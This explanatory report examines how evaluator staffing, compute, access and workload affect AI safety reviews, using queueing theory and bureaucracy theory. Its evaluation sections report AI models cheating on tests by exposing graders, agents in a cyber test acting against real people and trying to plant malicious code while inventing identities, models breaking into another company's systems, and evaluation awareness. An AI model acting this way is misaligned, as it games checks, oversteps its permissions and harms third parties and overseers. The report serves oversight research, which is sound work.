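# How Evaluator Staffing, Funding and Workload Affect the Depth, Scope and Speed of AI Safety Reviews

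## What AI safety reviewers do and what limits them

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Testers look for abilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. They also try to get past the safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop ordinary users from using those abilities. The large developers test their own models, and several also let outside evaluators test them.

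An outside evaluation needs people who know the subject, access to the model, computing power to run it, and time. If any of these runs short, the testing becomes shallower, narrower or slower.

### The evaluators

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has more than a hundred technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which reports since autumn 2026 call CAISSI. METR, a non-profit, focuses on the risk of people losing control of AI systems and is best known for measuring how long a task a model can finish unaided. Apollo Research looks for deception and for signs that a model knows it is being tested. It found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according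 to the news site Forkast. Commercial firms take narrower jobs. Irregular measures models' skill at cyberattacks, as in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, while Gray Swan tries to hijack models with instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Most reviewers take part only because the developer agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute gets early access from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and he has not ruled out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The White House finished a testing framework in August 2026, which is also voluntary. In September, CBS News' *White House framework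 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published it.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, METR (2026) described its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was frank about what went wrong. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's October 2024 account of how it designs and runs its tests, gives a clearer view of the preparation before such a test.

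Reviewers must first agree with the developer on what access they will get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

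*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of access for evaluators. Black-box access lets them put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the chance to retrain it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Deeper access also requires work from the developer, whose own staff have to build the secure arrangements, and the people who know how may be busy.

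The next step is testing. UK AISI does as much of this work as possible before the model arrives, because a release may be days away once access begins. Its staff write up, review and approve the experiments in advance, and even draft the results report. They also prepare a risk model (the path by which an ability could lead to real harm), baseline scores from humans or older models, and the rules for marking answers. Expert time is the main constraint at this step, since specialists write the marking schemes and check the automatic graders against human scores. The most informative method, a trial of how much better people do with the model than without it, takes too long to use for every danger.

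The institute rations those hours in tiers. It starts with automated tests that take little staff time, follows a worrying result with manual work, and responds to a very worrying one with full teams of experts acting as attackers, which can take several weeks. This approach relies on the automated tests to flag problems when they should, which the institute listed as an open question. Evaluators also cannot adapt some tests until they have the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to build new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

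Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a task when given a plain request may succeed with a better prompt, different settings, extra training, its safeguards switched off, or scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools and lets it try repeatedly. Evaluators who skip this work can underestimate the model. They can also overestimate it by tuning prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

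Elicitation also uses computing power, and AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, shows how much the amount affects results. Evaluators cap how many tokens (chunks of text, roughly a word each) an agent may use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. When the institute raised the caps, about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber challenges were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. It also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the leading models complete four times out of five. This rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

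A small computing budget can make a model look safer than it is, because the longest and hardest tasks hit the cap first. On a health benchmark, however, every model's scores stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work.

After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts, the full record of what the agent wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate gives the share of tasks solved, but not how the model solved them or whether a software bug stopped it. Reading transcripts was decisive in METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, it hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the answer.

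METR usually measures the length of task a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, well outside the range the tasks can measure, if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

CAISI judged it infeasible to check every transcript for cheating by hand, so it built a system of AI reviewers to search them. METR had done something similar with GPT-5 a year earlier, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). These tools let experts cover more transcripts, but a person still has to decide what a flagged passage means.

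METR's main measurement was unusable, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Much of that conclusion therefore rested on OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the text. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

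The developer decides whether and when to release a model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its next major model, on the day it released the model. The card includes results from an outside reviewer, Gray Swan, which used 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks to estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing obliged OpenAI to wait for these results. UK AISI does not ask for the power to make developers wait, and states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Calendar time therefore limits reviewers, because a finding that arrives after release can still lead to a fix but can no longer hold the model back.

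### Capacity, depth and scope

An evaluator's capacity is the review work it can do in a given time with its staff, money, computing power and access to models. The scarcest of these sets the limit, so more computing power helps little if nobody on the team is free to read transcripts. Utilisation is the share of capacity that incoming work takes up, and slack is the capacity left after required reviews. An evaluator that can do twelve standard evaluations a year and receives nine has a utilisation of 75% and slack of three evaluations.

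An evaluator's capacity can fall even when its budget is not cut. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, moved several teams onto security work, and could not resume most testing until around the start of October.

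Review depth is the probability that a review finds a given flaw, if the flaw exists and falls within the questions the review asks. It differs from flaw to flaw. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens had zero depth for the 20-hour network attack, because the ability existed but the test could not have found it. Raising the token cap increases depth. Review scope is the set of questions, risks and documents that a review covers. UK AISI's societal-impacts team added scope when it took on criminal misuse as a subject in the institute's first year.

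When capacity is fixed, reviewers must trade depth against scope. Two hundred expert hours allow forty hours per question if a review covers five questions, but only twenty-five if it covers eight. The eight-question review produces a longer report but is less likely to catch any particular flaw.

### Telling justified growth from scope creep

Scope creep is growth in a review's scope that neither a new risk nor the decision at hand justifies. Adding a question is justified if its answer could change a decision and the risk it concerns has changed or someone has learned something new about that risk. If neither condition holds, the addition is scope creep. If only one holds, the addition needs an argument.

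In 122 test runs over four days in July, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. eWeek reported that in the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over its maintainer. By 28 September, UK AISI had a new evaluation that simulates such attacks, in which GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models.

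The risk had clearly changed. The answer could also affect decisions, because OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, although Astra itself was already on sale. After a similar incident, OpenAI had built its own test, which placed forbidden shortcuts beside very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcuts 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. The new question was related to the one OpenAI had tested but didn't duplicate it, since the models ranked in opposite orders on the two.

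The second question can also be a reason to drop a test. OpenAI dropped two older evaluations of hidden-instruction attacks because recent models nearly always pass them, so a pass no longer gave much information.

It is doubtful whether reviewers should audit the whole company as well as its models, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Their audits would cover governance, information security, internal use of AI, and social effects such as addiction. They argue that risk arises from the way models, hardware and management interact, so a sound test of one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Events since January have strengthened part of this argument. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, before any release. METR also holds that traditional pre-deployment evaluations cannot show whether models are merely getting better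 at evading their monitors, because finding out takes deep access to internal systems.

The extra scope is harder to justify on the second question. It is not obvious which launch would stop because of a weakness in a company's governance records, or how a two-week review could determine whether a product is addictive. Much depends on the timing of the review. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically and keep event-triggered reviews for releases and serious incidents. On that schedule, the additional topics could inform separate decisions, but covering them in every release review would often be scope creep.

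### False clearance and needless delay

A review can fail in two ways. False clearance means letting through a product with a serious flaw that a better review would have found. Missing a flaw that no feasible test could have found doesn't count, because it doesn't reflect on the reviewer. Needless delay is time added to a release without improving the decision. Time spent on a test that comes back clean is not needless if, beforehand, the test could have produced a different result that changed the decision.

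Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more time and resources miss fewer dangerous abilities, and that they also raise fewer false alarms because they can repeat a surprising test before reporting it. More calendar time alone helps less. The developer may keep changing the model during a long review, and the released version may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

### Two explanations for growing requirements

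Review bodies in many fields tend to ask for more over time, and there are two rival explanations. One is that reviewers with spare time find more to ask for. Each extra question looks sensible by itself, and few people gain anything by removing one. The other is that overloaded reviewers ask for more to protect themselves. A reviewer who cannot study a file properly can still request another document, which gives the reviewer more time and leaves a record of diligence in case something goes wrong.

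The two accounts have opposite implications for hiring and budgets. Hiring reviewers will lengthen the list of requirements if spare time drives its growth, but shorten it if overload does. A tight budget will restrain the list in the first case, while cuts will lengthen it in the second.

Workload and requirements affect each other, so it is difficult to tell which is driving a change. When backlogs and requirements grow together, overload may have lengthened the requirements, or longer requirements may have caused the backlog. A new danger can also increase both, as the July incident did when it gave UK AISI a new subject to test and took staff away from testing. The useful evidence comes from cases where staffing or workload changed for an unrelated reason, and requirements then either changed or stayed the same.

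## What queueing theory predicts about workload, delay and depth

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. Telephone engineers developed it in the early twentieth century, and it applies wherever work arrives at irregular times and a limited staff has to handle it. For AI evaluators, it predicts how much longer reviews will take as the workload rises, and how much depth reviewers will sacrifice to keep pace. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for real evaluators.

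### The simplest queue

Imagine an evaluator that reviews one AI model at a time, in order of arrival. It can finish μ (mu) reviews a year on average, and λ (lambda) models arrive each year. Models arrive at random and independently of one another, and the length of a review varies a good deal around its average. The average time from a model's arrival to the end of its review, in years, is then:

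time in system = 1/(μ − λ)

Suppose μ is 12 reviews a year, so a review takes a month of work. With 6 arrivals a year, a model spends two months in the system. With 9 arrivals it spends four months, and with 11 it spends a full year. The work on each model is still one month, and the rest is waiting. Going from 6 arrivals to 9 adds two months, and going from 9 to 11 adds eight.

Models wait even when the evaluator has slack, because arrivals bunch. If nine models arrived at even intervals over a year and each review took exactly a month, none would wait. In practice, three may arrive together after a quiet spell, and the evaluator can't use the idle weeks before they arrived to review them. A busier evaluator has fewer quiet spells in which to clear a bunch.

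Now suppose the evaluator adds tests that lengthen every review by a quarter. It can finish only 9.6 reviews a year.

| Models arriving per year | Time in system, μ = 12 | Time in system, μ = 9.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 3.3 months |
| 9 | 4 months | 20 months |
| 11 | 12 months | no limit: the backlog grows by 1.4 reviews a year |

With 9 arrivals, about one extra week of work per model lengthens the average time by sixteen months. With 6 arrivals, the same work adds little more than one month. The delay from a new requirement therefore depends heavily on how busy the evaluator is, and most of it falls on models further back in the line. Reviewers can easily overlook this when they judge each proposed test by the hours it takes.

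Adding capacity has an equally large effect. With 9 reviews arriving a year, raising capacity (μ) from 12 to 15 reviews a year cuts the average turnaround from four months to two, provided the reviews stay the same length.

These figures are long-run averages, and a busy queue takes a long time to reach its average. A standard measure of that time is 1/(√μ − √λ)², which gives about a year for μ = 12 and λ = 6, nearly five years for 12 and 9, and about a century for 9.6 and 9. In the last case, an evaluator that started with no backlog would have roughly three models waiting or under review after a year, against a long-run average of fifteen. Its average delay would approach 20 months only if nothing changed for decades. An overloaded evaluator would see its backlog grow slowly, and could easily mistake the early years for a temporary problem.

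### When the release date does not move

The formula assumes that a model waits for as long as its review needs. AI developers usually set the deadline, so reviewers do what they can in the time available.

An evaluator with 30 testers and a window of 20 working days has 600 person-days for testing. A single model would get all 600, but four models arriving together would get 150 each. All four reviews would still finish on time, but each would be less thorough.

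How much depth a review loses when staffing falls depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose a flaw takes 300 person-days to find on average, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day they search. The chance of finding it within t person-days is 1 − e^(−t/300), or 86% with a full team's 600 days and 39% with a quarter of that. For an easy flaw that takes 30 days on average, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 99%. For a very hard flaw that takes 3,000 days, it falls from 18% to 5%. Thin reviews therefore still catch the obvious problems, as Charnock and colleagues argue of short evaluations.

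Fixed setup work makes the loss worse. Each new model needs an access agreement, working software and checks that the tests run properly. If that takes 100 person-days per model, a single model gets 500 days of searching, while four models get only 50 each. Quadrupling the load cuts the searching time per model by a factor of ten, and the chance of finding the 300-day flaw falls from 81% to 15%.

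At that point the team may do better by reviewing fewer models. If each of the four has one such flaw, four thin reviews find 0.6 of them on average, while two fuller reviews find almost one. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, proved a general version of this result for an operator who watches camera feeds and decides what each one shows. If every extra second on a task adds less than the one before, the operator should divide the time equally. But studies of human decisions suggest an S-shaped curve, in which the first seconds add little, the next add a lot, and later ones add little again. In that case the operator should skip some tasks. With ten tasks and thirty seconds, the paper's best policy drops six tasks and gives 7.5 seconds to each of the other four. On the paper's curve, that yields about 3.7 correct answers, against 1.2 if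 all ten tasks get three seconds each.

In one queueing analysis of tasks that lose value while they wait, the best time per task shrinks as the loss from waiting grows, until it reaches a critical length and then drops straight to zero. A review below a certain depth therefore isn't worth starting.

This result applies imperfectly to AI. The operator in the problem scores a point for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong or skipped one, and all the tasks are alike. An evaluator that skips a dangerous model contributes to a false clearance, and AI models differ greatly in how dangerous they are likely to be. The result is still a reason to choose deliberately which models get a full review, because spreading testers evenly by default can be a poor choice when each review takes a large fixed amount of work.

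The opposite arrangement protects depth and lets delay grow. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in high-stakes fields, caps the time an institution spends on review in each period and puts the remaining work in a backlog. The cap limits the reviewers' load but not the backlog. The expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers finish work. If 650 person-days of work arrive each month and the cap is 600, the backlog grows by 50 person-days a month, and after a year new work waits a month before review begins.

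### Reviewers who decide how thorough to be

So far someone else has set the length of the review. In practice reviewers largely decide for themselves when they have done enough.

*Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* (Hopp, Iravani and Yuen, 2007) models a queue in which workers decide when each task is finished. A short 2006 version of the paper contrasts bank tellers and checkout clerks, whose tasks end at an obvious point, with engineers, physicians and financial analysts, who judge when to stop. Organisations normally absorb an irregular flow of work by keeping spare capacity, holding inventory or letting customers wait. Discretion adds another way, because workers can lower the quality of each job when the line gets long and raise it again when the line is short.

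Hopp and his co-authors studied systems of one and two workers. They worked out the best policy for how long to spend on each task and proved that adding capacity may increase congestion, so hiring more staff may lengthen the queue. According to Tong and Rajagopalan's *Pricing and Operational Performance in Discretionary Services*, the model's main assumptions are that a job needs some minimum time, more time adds value at a diminishing rate, workers adjust the time to the load, and the amount of work arriving does not depend on how well they do it.

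A simplified model shows when this happens. Suppose the evaluator with 9 arrivals a year, one month of work per review and four months in the system doubles its staff, and that this doubles its speed. The reviewers choose one standard length of review by weighing the value of deeper testing against the harm of keeping models waiting. The result depends on how quickly the value of extra work declines.

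| After the staff doubles | Work per review | Time in system |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers keep the old requirements | unchanged | 0.8 months |
| Doubling the work on a review cuts the value of the next day's testing to a quarter | 1.8 times as much | 2.8 months |
| Doubling the work cuts it to a half | 2 times as much | 4 months |
| Doubling the work cuts it to about 70% | 2.1 times as much | 4.9 months |

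With more staff, an extra day of testing delays other models less, so reviewers test each model for longer. If later days of testing are worth much less than earlier ones, reviewers add only a few days, and most of the new capacity goes into faster reviews. If later days are worth nearly as much, the added testing uses slightly more than the new capacity. Adding staff shortens the total time a model spends waiting and being tested if doubling the testing cuts the value of the next day by more than half, and lengthens it if the cut is smaller.

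Testing AI models may well be on the slow side of that line, at least for some risks. Agents' scores on hard cyber tasks kept rising as UK AISI raised the agents' token budgets, whereas scores on a health benchmark levelled off early. This suggests that extra staff on a cyber team would mostly test more deeply, while extra staff on health questions would finish sooner. Token budgets are only a rough stand-in for staff time, so this is a guess about the direction of the effect.

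Reviews can take longer after a hiring round without being wasteful. The reviewers in this example are doing what is best by their own valuation, and the extra time makes their reviews deeper. Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available, describes a different case, in which the added work is worth little. Average review time can rise in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether the added tests could have changed a decision.

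In these queues, a heavier load makes reviews shorter but doesn't lead reviewers to ask for more. Explaining growing requirements by overload therefore requires a factor the theory leaves out, such as fear of blame.

### Trading quality against speed

Anand, Paç and Veeraraghavan (2011), in *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, asked the same question about a business with customers who can stay away. Value rises with the time spent on each customer, and customers decide whether to join by weighing quality, price and the wait. The provider sets price and speed to earn as much as possible. Li, Jiang and Yuan (2019), in *Managing Price and Service Rate in Customer-Intensive Services Under Social Interactions*, write out the arithmetic while extending the analysis. The value of the service falls by α for each extra customer per year that the provider can serve, a customer's time costs c per year, and the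 time in the system is the familiar 1/(μ − λ). The best speed is:

μ = λ + √(c/α)

The gap between the service rate μ and the arrival rate λ is constant whatever the demand, and so is the time in the system. Suppose the gap is 3 reviews a year. With 6 arrivals a year, the provider works at a rate of 9 a year and spends 1.3 months on each review. With 9 arrivals, it works at a rate of 12 and spends a month on each. With 11, it works at a rate of 14 and spends about 26 days. Customers are in the system for four months in every case, so the workload affects only quality. Turnaround times can therefore stay steady while reviews get less thorough every year.

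Anand and his co-authors also found that as the number of competing providers increases, prices rise and each provider becomes slower. The formula suggests that this happens because each provider gets a smaller share of the customers, which lowers its λ and therefore its best speed. The result depends on customers who want careful work and are willing to pay for it, such as patients choosing a doctor. An AI developer choosing an evaluator may prefer a fast and quiet review, since the benefit of a deep one goes mostly to the public, which isn't a party to the contract. In that case, competition would push evaluators to work faster.

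The theory does not fit government institutes well either, since they do not set a price to maximise revenue. It fits commercial testing firms better, though the basis of payment also matters there. Tong and Rajagopalan compared a fixed fee with billing by the hour. Hourly billing gives customers more time than the provider's most profitable scheme would, but fewer customers get served. A fixed fee has the opposite effects.

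Evidence that reviewers behave as the theory recommends is mixed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) studies a diagnostician who runs a series of imperfect tests while other people wait. Under certain conditions, the diagnostician should accept weaker evidence as the line grows, and the best policy sometimes even means giving a diagnosis that the test results weigh against. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory experiment on a similar problem. Participants adjusted too little to the length of the line. They stopped testing too soon when it was short and further testing cost little, and continued too long when it was crowded. As a result, they had lower accuracy and higher congestion costs than under the best policy.

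The experiment counts against a simple version of the spare-time explanation, because participants with spare time tested too little. But they were making quick decisions in a laboratory, with no career at stake and no colleagues proposing new tests, so the result is weak evidence of how an institution behaves over several years.

### How well the theory fits AI reviews

The simple formula assumes an endless supply of independent customers, but AI evaluators have very few. By May 2026, five American developers had agreed to voluntary testing before release: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). If each developer has at most one model in the queue, the backlog can never exceed five. If each review takes a month and a quarter,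 the last model in a full queue would get its result in about six months, not twenty. Delay still rises steeply as the evaluator approaches full capacity, but it levels off once every developer is waiting, instead of growing without limit as it does in the formula.

Developers can also respond to the service they get. *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers* (Wang, Debo and colleagues, 2010) studied telephone lines where nurses advise callers, who decide whether to call based on how accurate and how busy they expect the line to be. Adding staff might also increase congestion there. A better-staffed AI evaluator could likewise attract models that developers would otherwise have released without outside review. That would lengthen the queue but probably leave the public better off.

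Releases also come in clusters, which makes the problem worse than the formula implies. Developers compete, so one launch can hurry another. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, treated the releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a single jump in cyberattack ability, for which the federal government was largely unprepared. Suppose 12 models arrive over a year in three groups of four, and each group has a one-month testing window. The 30 testers can supply 7,200 person-days in the year, but only 1,800 of them fall inside a window. Each model therefore gets 150 person-days, rather than the 600 it would get if the work were spread evenly over the year.

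Whether an evaluator has enough staff therefore depends on its capacity in the busiest month, and an average over the year is a poor guide. Evaluators can do some of that month's work earlier. The experiments that UK AISI writes and approves before a model arrives are a form of inventory, in the sense that Hopp and his co-authors use. This preparation helps only with questions that the staff could foresee, and elicitation and reading transcripts still require the model.

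The formula assumes a single team that takes one model at a time, but evaluators also run reviews side by side. Parallel work does not remove the long delays that come from running close to capacity. Suppose the evaluator that finishes 12 reviews a year splits into three teams, each of which takes three months per review. With 9 arrivals a year, the average time in the system is 5.3 months instead of 4, because each review takes longer even though fewer models wait in line. If every review takes 25% longer, the average rises to about 21 months, almost the same as for the single team.

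CAISI describes its teams as small and frequently collaborating, so they may not be as separate as they look. Two reviews running in parallel may both need the same few biologists or hackers, and a queue then forms for those people's time.

Sharing work between evaluators could ease the peaks. Two separate evaluators, each with μ = 12 and 9 arrivals a year, take four months per model, while a merged one with μ = 24 and 18 arrivals takes two. CAISI and UK AISI have already tested a model jointly, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. But Hopp and his co-authors found that pooling helps less when workers choose their own depth, probably because reviewers in separate lines cope with some of the peaks by cutting quality. Pooling may still be worthwhile for the depth it restores, but it is unlikely to halve waiting times.

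The hardest limit on review length is how quickly developers replace their models. METR published its account of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by late September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on sale. A review that takes four months may end when its model is no longer the developer's best. Wu and You, in *Service Rate Differentiation for Homogeneous Impatient Customers*, examined queues in which longer service is worth more but customers leave if they wait too long. Even when all the customers are alike, giving some a long service and others a short one can be better than giving everyone the average, and the evaluator never needs more than two combinations of service length and wait.

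That result gives some support for offering a full review and a light one rather than many intermediate grades. The proof treats customers as a continuous flow through a large pool of staff, which poorly describes five developers and a few dozen specialists. Giving up also has a different effect here, because a developer who abandons a voluntary review can sell the model without one, whereas a customer who gives up on a call centre goes without the service.

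Openly released models are the exception. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and NIST lists items on both it and its predecessor, GLM-5.2. When reviewers first get a model at the same time as the public, no pre-release window limits their testing. The queue formula fits this work better, and a heavy workload should delay findings.

The fixed-window and discretionary theories describe pre-release reviews better than the simple queue does. Both imply that a rising workload will mostly reduce depth and barely change turnaround times. Researchers therefore have to measure the effects of workload by the hours reviewers spend on each case or the flaws they miss. The theory does not predict how hiring will affect review times, because that depends on who decides what a review must contain. More staff will shorten reviews if the requirements stay the same, but may lengthen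 them if reviewers are free to add more.

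## Why reviewers add requirements and seldom remove them

Queueing theory predicts how long a review takes once its requirements are set, but it doesn't explain why the requirements grow or whether extra staff would make them grow faster. Historians, economists and lawyers have proposed several mechanisms, mostly after watching government offices, and these imply different effects of adding staff.

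### Work that fills the time

The best-known version of the spare-time explanation comes from the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson. In an essay for *The Economist*, Parkinson (1955) described an elderly lady who takes all day to send a postcard that a busy man would send in three minutes. He argued that office work expands in the same way, and that two habits of officials expand it further. An official who feels overworked asks for two subordinates, because a single colleague of equal rank would be a rival for promotion. The subordinates then make work for each other. In his example, seven people work on a reply that one person used to write, and the senior official strikes out most of their changes and, late in the evening, sends the letter he would have written alone.

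Parkinson's main figures came from the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928 the navy lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Parkinson anticipated the reply that submarines and aircraft had made the work more complex, and pointed out that the number of dockyard officials grew by only 40%, about half as fast as the staff in London.

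Parkinson's essay is a satire, and its statistics are part of the joke. He divided 78% growth by fourteen years to get 5.6% a year, but the compound rate is about 4.2%. His closing formula adds hours of work to years of age. His evidence comes from two departments he picked himself, which is not enough to establish a law.

Parkinson's story does not by itself explain growing requirements, because his seven officials produce the same letter as before and ask nobody outside the office for anything. The spare-time explanation also has to assume that reviewers spend some of their spare time on questions for the applicant. If they do, more slack would lead to longer lists of requirements. Staff cuts would shorten the lists and let few extra flaws through, because reviewers would drop unnecessary requirements first. Asking staff whether they are busy would not test this explanation, since everyone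 in Parkinson's office is busy.

### Agencies that seek larger budgets

The economist William Niskanen assumed that agency heads want larger budgets, because power, reputation, perks and ease of management tend to rise with the budget. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) also assumes that a legislature pays an agency a lump sum for its whole programme and cannot buy the work unit by unit. The agency can therefore get funding for work that costs more than it is worth, as long as its more valuable work makes up the difference.

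In his main example, the legislature values the first unit of output at about 200 and each further unit at 1 less than the one before. A competitive industry with the same costs would produce 100 units, and the agency produces about 167, the last of which costs 158 and is worth 33. If the units are questions in a safety review, the agency asks two-thirds more than it should, but an efficiency audit would find no fault because the agency wastes nothing on any single question.

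In Niskanen's model, an agency wastes money only when demand is very strong. If the first unit is worth 400 and costs are unchanged, the agency produces 400 units on a budget of 80,000 but needs only 70,000. Niskanen expected new agencies to watch their costs closely, and older agencies, or those facing a rapid rise in demand, to care little about them. AI evaluators are new and face a rapid rise in demand, so these expectations conflict for them.

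Critics objected that legislatures are not passive buyers and that officials want things besides money. According to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013), Niskanen came to share some of these doubts after publishing the full theory as a book in 1971. In 1975 he proposed that officials care about the gap between their budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. Civil service rules stop them from taking this money as pay, so they use it to make their jobs more comfortable, for example by not managing their staff very hard. They also hide it from the legislature, which might otherwise cut their next budget. Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots for their agency's work.

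The evidence for the theory is weak. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) derived two testable predictions, one about how demand for public services responds to price and one about demand for public employees. Existing studies supported neither. Weimer calls the record mixed and notes that each test depends on assumptions about how closely the legislature watches the agency.

The two versions of the theory also differ on slack. In the 1971 version, extra money goes into more output, so a better-funded reviewer asks more questions. In the 1975 version, some of the money goes into making the reviewer's job easier, and the list of questions may not change. Budget cuts complicate both versions, because a backlog helps an agency argue for more money. An agency that wants a larger budget might keep the requirements that cause its backlog, and an outsider could easily mistake this for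 overload.

### Lopsided blame

Reviewers may add requirements out of fear of criticism, even if they don't care about budgets. In the 1979 essay *Regulation, Logic, and Ideology*, Yale law professor Mashaw argued that agencies tend to regulate when in doubt. Unnecessary delays and useless requests for information do harm, but the harm is hard to document, and officials can dismiss objections as the usual complaints of regulated firms. Failing to act looks irresponsible or even corrupt. Mashaw's impression from congressional hearings and audit reports was that Congress continually criticised agencies for regulating too little.

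The political scientist Daniel Carpenter turned part of this idea into mathematics. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled an agency that reviews drugs and wants to protect its reputation for safety. The agency watches trial results come in and keeps revising its estimate of how many people a drug would harm. Approval is irreversible for its reputation, because a later recall would only confirm the mistake. Waiting is therefore worth something even when the current estimate looks acceptable. The agency approves the drug when the estimated harm falls to this threshold:

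threshold = δA − value of waiting

A is the political gain from approval, and δ is a discount rate that makes the gain comparable with a yearly harm. The value of waiting shrinks as results accumulate. Suppose δA equals ten people harmed a year. A drug estimated to harm eight people a year would pass a simple cost-benefit test on the first day. But if waiting is then worth five, the agency approves the drug only if the estimate is five or lower. Much later, when waiting is worth only one, an estimate of nine is enough. Some drugs never reach the threshold, and the agency in effect rejects them without issuing a refusal.

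The agency in this model asks for more evidence than a simple cost-benefit test would, even though it isn't lazy, captured by industry or afraid of risk. But the gain from approval depends on how well patients organise, and the harm from delay is hidden only when the people who suffer from it are scattered or silent. AIDS campaigners swamped the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, while it was reviewing the drug ddI, and the FDA approved the drug quickly.

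Reviewers are blamed more for a harmful approval than for a delay, but this seems to affect AI evaluators less than drug regulators. The developers who lose money from a late release are few, rich and vocal. An evaluator that cannot block a release has not approved anything it could be blamed for, although it would be embarrassed if a developer had quoted its favourable report shortly before a disaster. Carpenter also found that firms with many past submissions get faster decisions, sometimes despite a below-average safety record, because the agency is less uncertain about them. AI evaluators also review the same few developers repeatedly. If Carpenter's explanation applies to them, they should need less new evidence each time, unless the AI models change faster than the evaluators learn.

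Carpenter's model does not include staffing. The risk of blame gives reviewers a reason to want more evidence at any level of staffing, but staffing probably affects how they get it. A reviewer with spare time can run another test, while an overloaded one can ask the developer for another document.

### The ratchet

Bardach and Kagan (1981) interviewed business executives, agency officials and field inspectors about safety and environmental rules. They concluded that agencies add rules much more easily than they remove them, and called this a ratchet effect. They blamed excessive regulation on cautious inspectors, who follow the rulebook to stay out of trouble, rather than on zealous ones.

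*Going by the Book* opens with an aluminium smelter whose lunchrooms had no rear exits. A federal rule required a second way out of public gathering places, and an inspector applied it to the lunchrooms in case molten metal spilled into the corridor and started a fire. This had never happened in the plant's 15 years. New doors would have cost $6,000 for each of ten lunchrooms, and the company's safety director said he could use that money to reduce real risks elsewhere.

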